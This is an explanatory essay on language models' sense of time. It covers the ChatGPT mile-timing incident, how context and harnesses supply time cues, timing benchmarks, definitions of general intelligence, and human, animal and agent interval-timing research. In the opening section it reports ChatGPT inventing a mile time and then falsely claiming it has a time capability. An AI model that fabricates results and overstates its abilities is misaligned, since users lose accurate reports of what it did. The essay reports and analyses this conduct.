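# Language Models' Sense of Time and Whether Its Weakness Blocks General Intelligence

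## What does it mean for a language model to have a sense of time?

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and produces them one at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, as do many coding and voice assistants. The models have no built-in clock. They often misjudge how long things take, and they can answer from information that is months out of date. Some critics think this is one reason language models will not reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. People debating this tend to merge three questions: whether a model can sense the passage of time unaided, whether it can use a clock, and whether it can manage a long activity. The answers can differ, just as many people who are bad at estimating an hour can still catch a train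 on time.

The weakness drew wide attention in the spring of 2026 through a joke video on TikTok. A user who posts as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, and it made up a time. Laurie Segall, host of the show Mostly Human, played the clip to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, Altman called the failure "a known issue", said the voice model could not start a timer, and estimated "maybe another year before something like that works well". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) reported the remarks on April 10. Husk then played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which replied, "I definitely have a time capability." He asked it to time another mile and said he had finished almost immediately, and ChatGPT gave his time as 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

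That is a believable mile time for an amateur, probably because the model drew on the many mile times in its training text. It had no other source for the number.

### What reaches the model

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and the developer then fixes them. When someone sends a message, ordinary software assembles a sequence of tokens: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents, perhaps a line with today's date. The sequence has to fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one moment. From the weights and the sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again. In symbols, each pass yields

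$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n;\ \theta)$$

where the $x$'s are tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The expression has no term for wall-clock time, meaning time in the outside world in seconds. If a user replies "done" after two seconds or after two weeks, the sequence is the same and so are the probabilities, unless the software adds a timestamp.

The model's own speed is missing too. Take a reply of 200 tokens. On hardware that produces 50 tokens a second it takes 4 seconds, and on hardware that produces 10 a second it takes 20. The two replies can match word for word. Nor does the name of the model settle the speed: in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an entry for September 29 introduces a faster service tier for GPT-6 Astra, which subscribers to one plan pick from a menu. A rough formula for the time a reply takes is

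$$T = w + \frac{n}{r}$$

with $w$ the time spent waiting in queues or for other programs, $n$ the number of tokens and $r$ the speed in tokens per second. The tokens are in the context, so a model has some access to $n$. It has none to $w$ or $r$ unless something writes them down.

A text model computes nothing between one reply and the next message, so waiting leaves even less behind than writing does. The voice mode that Husk tested worked in much the same way. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the company's earlier systems passed each spoken turn to the model as a separate block of audio. The large model started work only after a small program called a turn detector judged that the user had stopped talking. So the model received a request to time a run and, later, an announcement that the run was over,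 but it received no input for the silence in between, which it was supposed to measure. The model was also old. The programmer Willison (2026) dates it to the era of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Voice models since the incident

OpenAI replaced that model in July, three months after Altman's remarks. The new one is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time, and many times a second it either speaks, waits, interrupts or calls a tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) credits the design with "a better sense of time" but gives no measurement of it. The published evaluations cover the flow of conversation, science questions, web research and telephone support.

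Altman's year runs until April 2027, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT's voice mode can time a mile yet. OpenAI's help page for the feature, *ChatGPT Voice*, did not mention a timer in mid-November 2026, and the release notes from mid-August to the end of October don't announce one. The model might still manage it, because voice mode has been able to use plugins since September and a connected app could in principle supply the clock. But the help page also warns that a long pause may start the model talking even when the user has asked it to stay silent until called on, and timing a mile would involve a very long pause. ChatGPT does offer reminders, as *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) reported in June, but they follow a schedule the user sets in advance, so they can't serve as a stopwatch.

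Another AI company, Thinking Machines, has gone further in explaining how a voice model could keep time without a timer. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* contrasts standard models, which have the time only if a prompt provides it, with the "interaction models" that Thinking Machines previewed in May 2026. The company's *Interaction Models* describes cutting the conversation into micro-turns. The model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. Silence also takes up space in the sequence, so position in the sequence becomes a kind of clock. Four seconds is 20 micro-turns, and a mile in 7:42 would be 2,310.

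Thinking Machines built a test for this, TimeSpeak, with requests such as a reminder to breathe in and out every 4 seconds. A response earns credit only if its content and timing are both right. The company's model scored 64.7 percent, according to Particle News' *Thinking Machines unveils realtime interaction model that listens while it speaks*. Thinking Machines both wrote and ran the test.

Long durations are also difficult because a continuous stream fills the context window quickly. Thinking Machines names very long sessions as an unsolved problem. According to Uberti and Malkani, OpenAI compacts the older context while the conversation continues, then switches to a fresh copy of the model that holds the shorter version. If the compacted version does not record how long the deleted stretch lasted, a clock based only on position in the sequence omits that time.

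Independent tests of full-duplex systems measure conversational timing, a narrower skill than keeping a timer, and the results are mediocre. *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) put 12 such systems through 1,290 trials in English and Chinese, covering interruption, yielding, deliberate silence and speaking up unprompted. The systems often produced good content at the wrong moment or poor content at the right one.

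### Five abilities under one name

"Sense of time" covers at least five abilities, and a system can have some of them without the rest. None of them depends on whether the model feels time pass, which is a question about consciousness.

Reasoning about times described in text is the easiest part of a sense of time to give a model. If a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 75 minutes, a model can work out the arrival time from the text alone, whatever its own situation. Even a critic, Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, calls models' arithmetic "flawless" once a user states how many hours are available, though this is one user's judgment and not a benchmark score. Illingworth complains that the chatbot Claude recommended starting an online community, and called it low maintenance, without asking whether there was time to run one.

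Reading a clock face is a separate skill that depends on vision. A model that misreads the hands can still calculate correctly with a time given as text. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a set of 180 analog clocks, in September 2025. Illingworth reports that the best model score was 13.3 percent at launch and 66.7 percent a year later, compared with about 90 percent for people.

Whether a model can give the present date depends on whether the software supplies it. If the date is in the context, the model can copy it. Otherwise it can only guess from its training text, and because people keep using a model for months or years after that text ends, the guess tends to be too early. In a release note of August 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT can better account for a user's local time. ChatGPT's voice mode also uses the time zone of the user's device to interpret "today" and "tomorrow".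 OpenAI has given no accuracy figure for either change, and it still advises people to check date-sensitive answers and to state the exact date if something looks off. Supplying the date also doesn't update the rest of what a model learned, so it may state today's date correctly and still name last year's officeholder as the current one.

Tracking elapsed time, which is what Husk asked for, means knowing how long it has been since a given moment. A text model can do this only through time cues, which are anything in the context from which elapsed time can be inferred, such as a timestamp or a log line that gives the duration of a download. A streaming model can also use its position in the stream.

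A model needs more than a clock to predict how long its own work will take, because a clock measures only time that has already passed. It has to estimate how much work remains, how fast it works, and what delays it will meet. Its training text is full of human working times, but these are a poor guide, since a task that takes a programmer an afternoon may take a model a few minutes. Researchers can score these predictions against wall-clock time, the time the system actually takes to finish the task.

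To act within a time limit, a system must track elapsed time, predict how long its next step will take, and decide whether to take it. With three minutes left, it has to judge whether one more check will fit, and hand over what it has if it will not. Even a perfect clock does not guarantee that it will decide well, just as people with watches still miss deadlines. A user may also ask a system to keep working for a full hour, and one that finishes in four minutes has failed at duration-following, however good its answer is.

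### Tokens, turns, steps and seconds

The last two abilities matter most for agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a clock. Software called a harness runs the tools, keeps the history and selects the model's input. An agent's work has four natural units of time: tokens, turns (single messages from the user or the model), environment steps (single actions together with their results) and seconds. People set deadlines in seconds, the only one of these units that the model does not receive by default.

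The ratio between these units varies. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program and then goes to lunch. The figures below are invented and assume the agent writes 50 tokens a second.

| Event | Tokens added | Seconds passed | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a plan and a command | 300 | 6 | 0.02 |
| The program's tests run and print a result | 40 | 720 | 18 |
| The model writes the repair | 1,500 | 30 | 0.02 |
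| The user returns and types a reply | 10 | 3,600 | 360 |

The model's own writing makes up 97 percent of the tokens but less than 1 percent of the time. An agent that judged duration by the length of its transcript would conclude that the repair took longest, and would greatly underestimate the time spent on the tests and lunch. Counting steps is no better, because a step can take twelve minutes, like running the tests, or a few milliseconds, like opening a file. Counting turns is also unreliable, because the time between them depends on when the user replies.

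Training does not establish a constant rate between steps and clock time either. Agents do much of their practice in simulated environments, which can run faster than the real world or pause while the developer's computers do something else. A habit such as "give up after 50 steps" may correspond to a minute in training and half a day in use.

The harness can fix much of this by printing a duration next to each result. The 40 tokens from the tests would then include the 720 seconds they took, though the agent would still have to notice it. Micro-turns instead fix the rate in advance, at 200 milliseconds each. In the system Thinking Machines built, however, only the model that talks to the user runs at this fixed rate. It passes longer work to a second model, which runs asynchronously in the background, outside the stream that gives the first model its clock.

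## Why might a weak sense of time block general intelligence?

Mistiming a run is a nuisance, and so is a coding agent that loses track of a lunch hour. The claim that such failures keep language models from general intelligence goes much further. It rests on four premises:

1. General intelligence includes managing long activities that have time limits.
2. Managing such activities requires reliable judgement of time.
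3. Current language models lack reliable judgement of time.
4. Clocks, timestamps and ordinary training do not supply it.

The argument needs all four premises. If general intelligence does not include long, time-limited work, then poor timing is a narrow weakness, like tone-deafness in a person. If such work does not require judging time, a model might complete it by following a checklist while a scheduling program tracks the dates. If current models can already judge time, they don't have the weakness. Without premise 4, the other three show only that today's models fall short, and a problem that a few lines of clock code could fix would not be considered an obstacle to general intelligence.

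The argument also needs "reliable judgement of time" to mean the same thing in every premise, and it is most likely to go wrong here. If the phrase means sensing time unaided, text models plainly lack the ability, even when given a clock. But premise 2 is then false, since people run building sites and space missions by the clock. If it means judging time with a clock at hand, long work plausibly does require it, but experiments have to show whether models lack it. A critic who cites ChatGPT's invented mile time as proof of the weakness, and missed deadlines as proof that it matters, has switched from the first meaning to the second.

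A sound definition of general intelligence that leaves such work out would count against premise 1, and models that finish long projects while badly misjudging time would count against premise 2. Accurate timing would count against premise 3, and results already differ from model to model. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models to predict how long a task would take them, and GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the real duration. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked newer agents that could check a clock to work for a set length of time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. Predicting how long a task will take is different from working for a set time, but a premise about "current models" in general already looks too broad. To test premise 4, researchers can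 add a clock or some training and see whether the errors go away.

### Three versions of the argument

The practical argument is that an agent that cannot time itself cannot schedule, delegate or meet deadlines. Garikaparthi describes a manager agent that hands out parts of a job to other agents. It must choose between a quick method and a slower specialist, decide which parts to run in parallel, and know when to stop exploring and commit. These choices all depend on estimated durations, and errors in those estimates compound when one scheduler calls another. If each of three nested schedulers doubles the estimate it receives, the top-level estimate is wrong by a factor of eight.

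In negotiation, too, someone who does not notice that time is nearly up may hold out too long and lose the deal (Sehgal et al., 2026, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*). Sehgal and colleagues call temporal awareness a core component of intelligent strategic interaction and define it as three abilities: representing how much time has passed and how much remains, anticipating how other people's behaviour changes as time passes, and adjusting one's own strategy to match. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect the need for this awareness to grow as models take on speech and video. Unlike text, which can be read at any pace, speech and video run for a fixed time.

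These points make a good case that bad timing makes agents less reliable, but they support a conclusion about general intelligence only if premise 1 is true. Some timing errors are also easy to correct. If an agent's estimates were always six times too long, its harness could divide them by six. Erratic errors would do more damage because no fixed correction removes them.

The continuity version concerns learning. Suppose an agent sets the price of a shop's winter coats in September, and by January the unsold coats make it clear that the price was wrong. A human shopkeeper would price next year's coats differently, but the model's weights are the same as they were in September, and nothing inside it connects the decision with the unsold coats.

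David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), have made the best-known argument of this kind, which TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) summarises. Language models mostly work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next, so they aim for good results within each episode. Silver and Sutton want agents to have "their own stream of experience" over a long timescale, so that they can pursue distant goals and keep adapting. Sutton has since founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument for world models, which predict how a situation will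 change, overlaps with this one, though a system could predict consequences well and still never learn from what actually happens.

The missing ability here is lasting change in response to events, which a clock does not provide. A perfect stopwatch would not have helped with the coats, and a system that learned from every January's sales might still be very bad at timing a mile. Measurements of how well models estimate durations therefore provide very little evidence about the continuity version. Better evidence against it would be a system that improves because of outcomes that arrive weeks or months after its decisions, whether by changing its weights or by keeping notes.

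The strong version holds that intelligence is itself a process in time, so that a system with no real-time dynamics is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent. It is older than language models. In 1998 the philosopher Tim van Gelder defended what he called the dynamical hypothesis: cognitive agents are dynamical systems, where the dominant view in cognitive science took them to be digital computers. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together under a rule such as

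$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u)$$

where $x$ is the state of the system, $u$ is what reaches it from outside and $t$ is real time. A digital computation instead follows a rule like

$$s_{k+1} = F(s_k, u_k)$$

where $k$ merely counts steps. Nothing in the second rule fixes how long a step takes, and a program that runs on a slower machine performs the same computation. A language model that adds one token after another follows a rule of the second kind.

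*The Place of Time in Cognition*, a philosophical paper on this dispute, describes the dynamicists' complaint that models of thought as symbol manipulation leave out its timing, so modelers have to add it back with separate assumptions. The linguist Robert Port, van Gelder's collaborator, explains in *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* why this omission might matter. Mind, body and world share the same time, which lets them influence one another as events unfold. One of his examples is dancing to music.

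*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) applies a related idea to machine learning. It describes a neural network in which each artificial neuron has its own small model, and the network represents information through the synchrony between neurons. It argues that precise timing is as crucial as recurrence, in which a network's activity feeds back into itself. But time in this system is an internal sequence of steps, so even complete success would not show that intelligence needs a sense of seconds and minutes.

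Even if every known thinker is a dynamical system, something else might still be able to think, so the strong version doesn't follow from what brains are like. Van Gelder himself concludes only that cognitive systems "may well be" dynamical, and leaves the extent to empirical research. Digital computers can also approximate the first equation as closely as anyone likes by taking small enough steps. If they take those steps fast enough, they can interact with the world in real time, as the digital controllers of modern aircraft do. A defender of the strong version therefore has to explain what the approximation leaves out.

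### What definitions of general intelligence include

Premise 1 depends on what general intelligence means, and researchers have defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in several ways. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts human intelligence tests to score systems in ten equally weighted domains. Two Google DeepMind papers propose other schemes. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into levels by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties and proposes comparing systems with a sample of adults on each. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous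 systems that outperform humans at most economically ...".

| Definition | Judging elapsed time | Long-term memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No test | 10% for storage, 10% for retrieval | 1% |
| Morris and colleagues | No item | No item, but the ability to learn new skills is essential | No item |
| Burnell and colleagues | No separate item; related abilities appear under memory and problem solving, without weights | One of ten faculties, without weights | Part of one faculty, without weights |
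| OpenAI's charter | Only where valuable work depends on it | Only where valuable work depends on it | Only where valuable work depends on it |

None of them tests whether a system can track how long it has been working. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, with a test of musical rhythm, worth 1 percent, and a sample question about whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, which a model can answer from what it has read. They give another 10 percent to speed, but that measures how quickly a system works, not whether it can judge its own speed.

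Memory counts for far more than planning in the researchers' definition, which supports the continuity version of the argument. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall, including the full 1 percent for planning but 0 of 10 percent for storing new long-term memories. The researchers call this inability to store memories perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compare it to amnesia. The scores describe GPT-5, which dates from 2025, not current models.

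Even so, a system with no lasting memory could reach 90 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a total would mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, presses the point by asking whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can really count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain at once, and compares models under different ways of averaging. With ten domain scores $s_i$, the average is

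$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

and a lower exponent $p$ makes strengths count for less against weaknesses. Take a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in memory storage. At $p = 1$, the ordinary average, it gets 90 percent. At $p = 0.5$ it gets 81 percent, and as $p$ approaches 0 its score falls to nothing.

Weak timing would barely lower the score under any of these settings. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues added a stopwatch test to one of the domains and made it worth 1 percent of the total score, the same weight they give rhythm. A system that failed only that test would score about 99 percent both at $p = 1$ and as $p$ approached 0, because strict averaging penalizes the loss of a whole domain, and this system would lose only a small part of one. To make weak timing disqualifying, someone would have to argue that timing deserves its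 own domain or that weak timing lowers scores in the other domains.

Burnell and colleagues cover time more fully than the others. Their list includes memory for the order of events, reasoning about durations and temporal constraints, and prospective memory, which means remembering to do something when a cue arises. The cue can be a time, as when someone remembers to take a cake out of the oven at four. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But prospective memory is only one part of the memory faculty, and they leave open how to combine the parts into a score. They exclude response speed from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but still want evaluators to measure it.

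The approach of Morris and colleagues could support either side. They write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a given level. Timing a mile with a stopwatch is certainly such a task. But they also expect that a system will not have to pass every test, since individual people have gaps and are still generally intelligent.

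Definitions based on work give premise 1 its best support, because so much work has a deadline. Morris and colleagues describe a test by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Suleyman proposed it, however, for "artificial capable intelligence", a narrower idea than general intelligence. They also report tests by the psychologist Gary Marcus, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, where bad timing burns the food. But these definitions score only the result, so an AI that made the million with the help of an ordinary calendar program would pass.

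Premise 1 therefore holds in a modest form. Most of these accounts of general intelligence include the ability to carry out long projects, at least by implication, but none includes a personal sense of duration.

### People use clocks too

The main objection to the argument is that people also rely on clocks and calendars. An employee who sets an alarm for a meeting is no less intelligent for it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with their built-in tools and giving the same tools to the people they are compared with. By that rule, a fair test of whether a model can time a mile run would give a watch to both the model and the people.

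Defenders of the argument reply that people know when to check a clock. Someone who is waiting begins to suspect, partly because of the body's own timing, that a while has passed, and looks at the clock. A model has no such cue between messages. Having a clock is different from remembering to check it, an ability close to what psychologists call prospective memory.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) is the usual evidence for this reply. The researchers wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. People then judged whether the agent should look again, given how much time had passed. For example, a share price needs checking again within minutes, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent for agreement with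 the human judgements, where guessing would score 50 percent.

The models in this study were shown the time but failed to conclude from it that their information had gone stale. A harness that prints the time at every step spares models from having to remember to check it, but they still have to work out what it implies.

The comparison also favors people, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which the human judges leaned clearly one way. In the others, nearly half of the total, people were unsure or disagreed about whether to check again.

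### What kind of barrier?

"Barrier" can mean three things. A barrier in principle is a lack that no change to this kind of system could fix. An architectural barrier is one that only a different model design would remove. A training or interface gap is one that more suitable training or a better harness would remove. Premise 4 rules out the easiest repairs, so the argument requires a barrier of one of the first two kinds. A gap that engineers could close next year would delay general intelligence but not block it.

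Husk's mile shows how easily people can confuse a barrier in principle with an interface gap. No amount of training would let a text model time the run without a time cue, but one timestamp at each end would let it do so, which makes the problem an interface gap. That classification depends on whether "a system of this kind" means the model alone or the model with its harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to judge the whole system, though they admit that this is awkward, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

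Garikaparthi attributes the lack of a sense of time to models' architecture and holds that timestamps and other scaffolding will not be enough. But he also suggests training with explicit timing signals as one remedy, and if that worked, the lack would have been a training gap. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest a training gap, since instructions in the prompt did little for most models they tested, but further training aimed at the problem showed promise. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests provide stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could both check the time, but one followed the requested durations much less closely than the other. Both are language models, so merely being a language model cannot explain the difference.

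The continuity version has a better claim to describe an architectural barrier, because developers build and run these models with fixed weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts a model's weights as it gains experience. Engineers could disagree about whether adding such a module creates a new design or extends the old one, so even here the label "architectural" is open to dispute.

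Only the strong version describes a barrier in principle, and it would rule out intelligence in any program on a digital computer, including Continuous Thought Machines, however well the program kept time. But if a digital approximation of real-time dynamics is good enough for intelligence, the barrier is at most architectural.

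## How do people, animals and trained agents keep time?

People and animals can time short intervals without looking at a clock. A driver notices when a red light is taking too long, and a rat that can earn food every two minutes learns when to start trying. If this skill comes from a dedicated clock in the brain that intelligent behaviour depends on, language models lack a necessary part. If timing instead arises from other processes, such as memory or movement, a system might manage without a clock, or develop one in training without anybody designing it.

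### A stopwatch in the head

The best-known theory of an internal clock is scalar expectancy theory, which the psychologist John Gibbon proposed in 1977. Gibbon wanted to explain experiments in which an animal gets food for its first response after a fixed interval, say two minutes. A well-trained animal pauses after each feeding and starts responding about two thirds of the way through the wait. The theory accounts for this in four steps:

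1. A pacemaker in the brain emits pulses, like the ticks of a clock.
2. When the interval starts, a switch closes and an accumulator counts the pulses.
3. When the food arrives, the count goes into long-term memory as a record of how long the wait lasts.
4. On later trials the animal keeps comparing the running count with a remembered one, and responds once they are close enough.

The comparison uses a ratio. If $n$ is the running count and $m$ the remembered one, the animal responds when

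$$\frac{|m - n|}{m} < b$$

where $b$ is a fixed threshold. With $b$ at one third, an animal that expects food after 120 seconds starts responding at 80 seconds, and one that expects it after 30 seconds starts at 20.

The theory is named after the scalar property, the finding that the spread of animals' and people's timing estimates grows at least roughly in proportion to the interval. In symbols, $\sigma = c\,t$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, $t$ is the interval and $c$ is a constant. If a person's standard deviation is 10 percent of the interval, it is 1 second for a 10-second interval. If the estimates also follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall between 9 and 11 seconds. For a 60-second interval, the standard deviation is 6 seconds, and about two thirds of the estimates fall between 54 and 66 seconds.

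A pacemaker that only ticked at random would not produce this law, because early and late ticks would partly cancel out and the spread would grow with the square root of the interval. The person with a 1-second spread at 10 seconds would have a spread of about 2.4 seconds at 60 seconds, or 4 percent of the interval. The theory therefore needs an error that stretches or shrinks the whole interval, such as a pacemaker that runs fast on one trial and slow on the next, or a distorted memory of the target.

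The scalar property describes behaviour, and other mechanisms might produce it. Karmarkar and Buonomano (2007) grant in *Timing in the Absence of Clocks* that clock models fit much of the behavioural data, but point out that evidence from anatomy and neural recordings for an actual accumulator "remains elusive".

### Timing without a clock

Their alternative is that a network of neurons can tell time from its own changing state. If someone drops two pebbles into a pond a moment apart, the second lands among the ripples of the first, and the combined pattern shows how much time separated them, even though no part of the pond counts the time.

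Karmarkar and Buonomano simulated a network of 500 neurons to show how this could work in a brain. A brief tone changes the strength of the connections between neurons, which take a few hundred milliseconds to recover. If an identical tone arrives 100 milliseconds later, the network is in a different state and produces a different pattern of firing. Other neurons can learn to recognise that pattern as a sign of a 100-millisecond gap. Because nothing can reset the network on command, an irrelevant earlier sound should spoil the measurement.

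They tested this prediction on people. Participants judged whether the gap between the last two tones they heard was longer or shorter than a standard gap, and on some trials an extra tone came first. Someone with a mental stopwatch could discount the extra tone by restarting the stopwatch or subtracting the unwanted part. With a standard of 100 milliseconds, people could normally detect a difference of about 20 milliseconds. When the extra tone came at unpredictable moments, they needed a difference of 46 milliseconds, but an extra tone at a fixed moment did not impair them in this way. With a standard of 1,000 milliseconds, even an unpredictable extra tone had no effect. The results support network-state timing for very short intervals but do not rule out a more clock-like mechanism for intervals of a second or more.

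Recent work on mice also suggests that ordinary brain activity can act as a clock. Neurons in some areas grow steadily more active before an expected sight or sound, and neuroscientists long interpreted this ramp as a prediction. Georgia Tech's *A Neuroscientist Went Looking for Prediction. She Found Time Instead* describes experiments in which Farzaneh Najafi's laboratory found much the same ramps whether the cues came at regular or unpredictable times. The ramps also appeared in the first few trials of mice that had never encountered the cues and so could not have learned when to expect them. Najafi interprets the ramp as a recovery from the last event, which makes it a measure of the time since that event. *Metastable States of Multiscale Brain Networks* makes the broader claim that animals can estimate intervals without a specific system for sensing time, because local cortical circuits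 can do so.

### How accurate are people?

Human timing is also biased. In 1868 the physiologist Karl von Vierordt reported that people reproducing a range of durations make the short ones too long and the long ones too short. *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing* calls this the central tendency effect and connects it with the scalar property, since other information can influence a measurement more when the measurement is less reliable.

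In 2010, neuroscientists at the University of Washington showed volunteers two flashes and asked them to press a key when they thought the same interval had passed again. The intervals came from three overlapping ranges: 494 to 847 milliseconds, 671 to 1,023, and 847 to 1,200. An interval of 847 milliseconds was therefore the longest in the first range and the shortest in the last. People's responses drifted toward the average of the range they were working in, so they reproduced 847 milliseconds as a shorter time in the first range than in the last. The drift was greater for longer intervals, which people measure less precisely.

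This bias can reduce a person's overall error. The mean squared error of a set of estimates is the sum of their variance and their squared bias, so when someone's sense of time is noisy, leaning toward the usual duration can lower the variance by more than it raises the squared bias. A model that combined each noisy measurement with knowledge of the range of durations, and minimised the expected squared error, matched all six volunteers' behaviour better than a model that used the measurement alone. The volunteers had apparently learned both which intervals were common and how far to trust their own timing.

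The same patterns appear when people judge more natural material than laboratory flashes. In *Temporal Context Influences the Perceived Duration of Everyday Actions*, Schlichting, Damsma and colleagues (2018) showed people animated clips of someone doing everyday tasks and asked them to reproduce how long each action took. Participants' answers varied more than in typical laboratory studies, but the spread still grew in proportion to the duration, and the length of one action still influenced how people judged the next.

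People make larger errors when they predict how long their own work will take. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate it the planning fallacy. In the classic 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 university students finishing their honours theses when they expected to submit them. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Only about 30 percent finished by their predicted date. The students also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even that average, 49 days, was too short.

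The students had calendars and presumably knew what day it was, so a better internal clock would not have helped them. People asked to think aloud while making predictions mostly described how the work would go and said little about how long similar work had taken before. In another experiment, people who had to connect their predictions with relevant past experience no longer showed the optimistic bias. Predicting one's own working time therefore depends heavily on using records of earlier work, and adults of normal intelligence often do it badly. They tend to underestimate the time they will need, whereas GPT-5 overestimated sixfold.

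### What survives in amnesia

Studying people with severe amnesia can test how much intelligent behaviour depends on a continuous sense of one's own past. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure important for forming memories. Afterwards Molaison, known in research as H.M., could hold a conversation and score above average on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events.

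In 1973 Whitman Richards asked H.M., a patient with amnesia, to reproduce intervals of between 1 second and 5 minutes. Up to about 20 seconds, H.M. did as well as other people. Beyond that his reproductions were much too short, and the shortfall grew with the interval. Extending the trend, Richards estimated that an hour would seem like three minutes to H.M., and a year like three hours. Those estimates go far beyond the intervals Richards tested, and they come from a single patient. The break at 20 seconds suggests that H.M. could time whatever he could still hold in mind, and that longer intervals required a kind of memory he had lost.

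K.C., a Canadian man who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, could not recall a single experience from his own life or imagine a future one. Asked what he would be doing the next day, he said he didn't know and described his mind as blank. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports that much of his understanding of time was nevertheless intact. He explained that the past cannot be changed but the future can. He also placed 10 of 15 events from his life before the accident in the right order on a timeline, and he did not know about four of the five he misplaced.

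K.C. put those events too close together and too near the present, and he usually underestimated his age by about ten years. Language models that have to guess the date err in the same direction, perhaps for a similar reason, since most of his knowledge, like theirs, dated from before a cutoff.

K.C. could also take the future into account when making choices. When offered hypothetical choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, he was about as willing to wait as 18 people of similar age. But he could not name anything he regretted, although he could explain what regret is.

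*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* takes the opposing view that severe amnesia damages a person's constant awareness of past and future. The dispute is partly about what "temporal consciousness" means. Craver and colleagues accept that K.C. lacked it if it means only remembering and imagining personal experiences. They object to researchers who start from this definition and then conclude that patients like K.C. cannot understand time or care about the future.

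H.M. and K.C. therefore count against a broad reading of premise 2, on which intelligent thought about time requires either an accurate sense of minutes and hours or a store of remembered experiences. Their cases weaken the continuity version of the argument much less, because a person who cannot remember yesterday's work would struggle to carry a project through several months without notes and helpers, however well he understood deadlines. Both men could also form memories normally while growing up, so their cases show that an adult can keep a grasp of time after losing that ability, but not that anyone could acquire a grasp of time without it.

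### Agents that learned to keep time

Researchers can use artificial agents to test whether timing can develop from scratch. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) used the same two-flash task that psychologists give to people. None of the agent designs they tested included a clock. The agent looked at a simulated screen and could only move its gaze. A red flash started an interval of 167 to 1,667 milliseconds, a yellow flash ended it, and the agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. It earned a reward if its timing was close enough.

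One kind of agent had a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each video frame to the next. It learned the task almost perfectly and could handle intervals that were not in its training. Inside the network, the researchers found activity much like the accumulator in Gibbon's theory. It rose steadily after the red flash, began to fall at the yellow flash, and returned to its starting level when as much time had passed since the yellow flash as between the two flashes.

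The other kind had a feedforward network, which computes each action from the current frame alone, so it had no internal record of how long it had waited. It still learned to time the intervals, though more slowly and less accurately. After the red flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path until the yellow flash appeared. Its gaze travelled further during longer intervals, so its position on the screen indicated how much time had passed. The agent then moved its gaze along another path to the target. Deverett and colleagues compare this to a study in which rats learned to wait for a set time by performing a fixed routine of movements that took that long.

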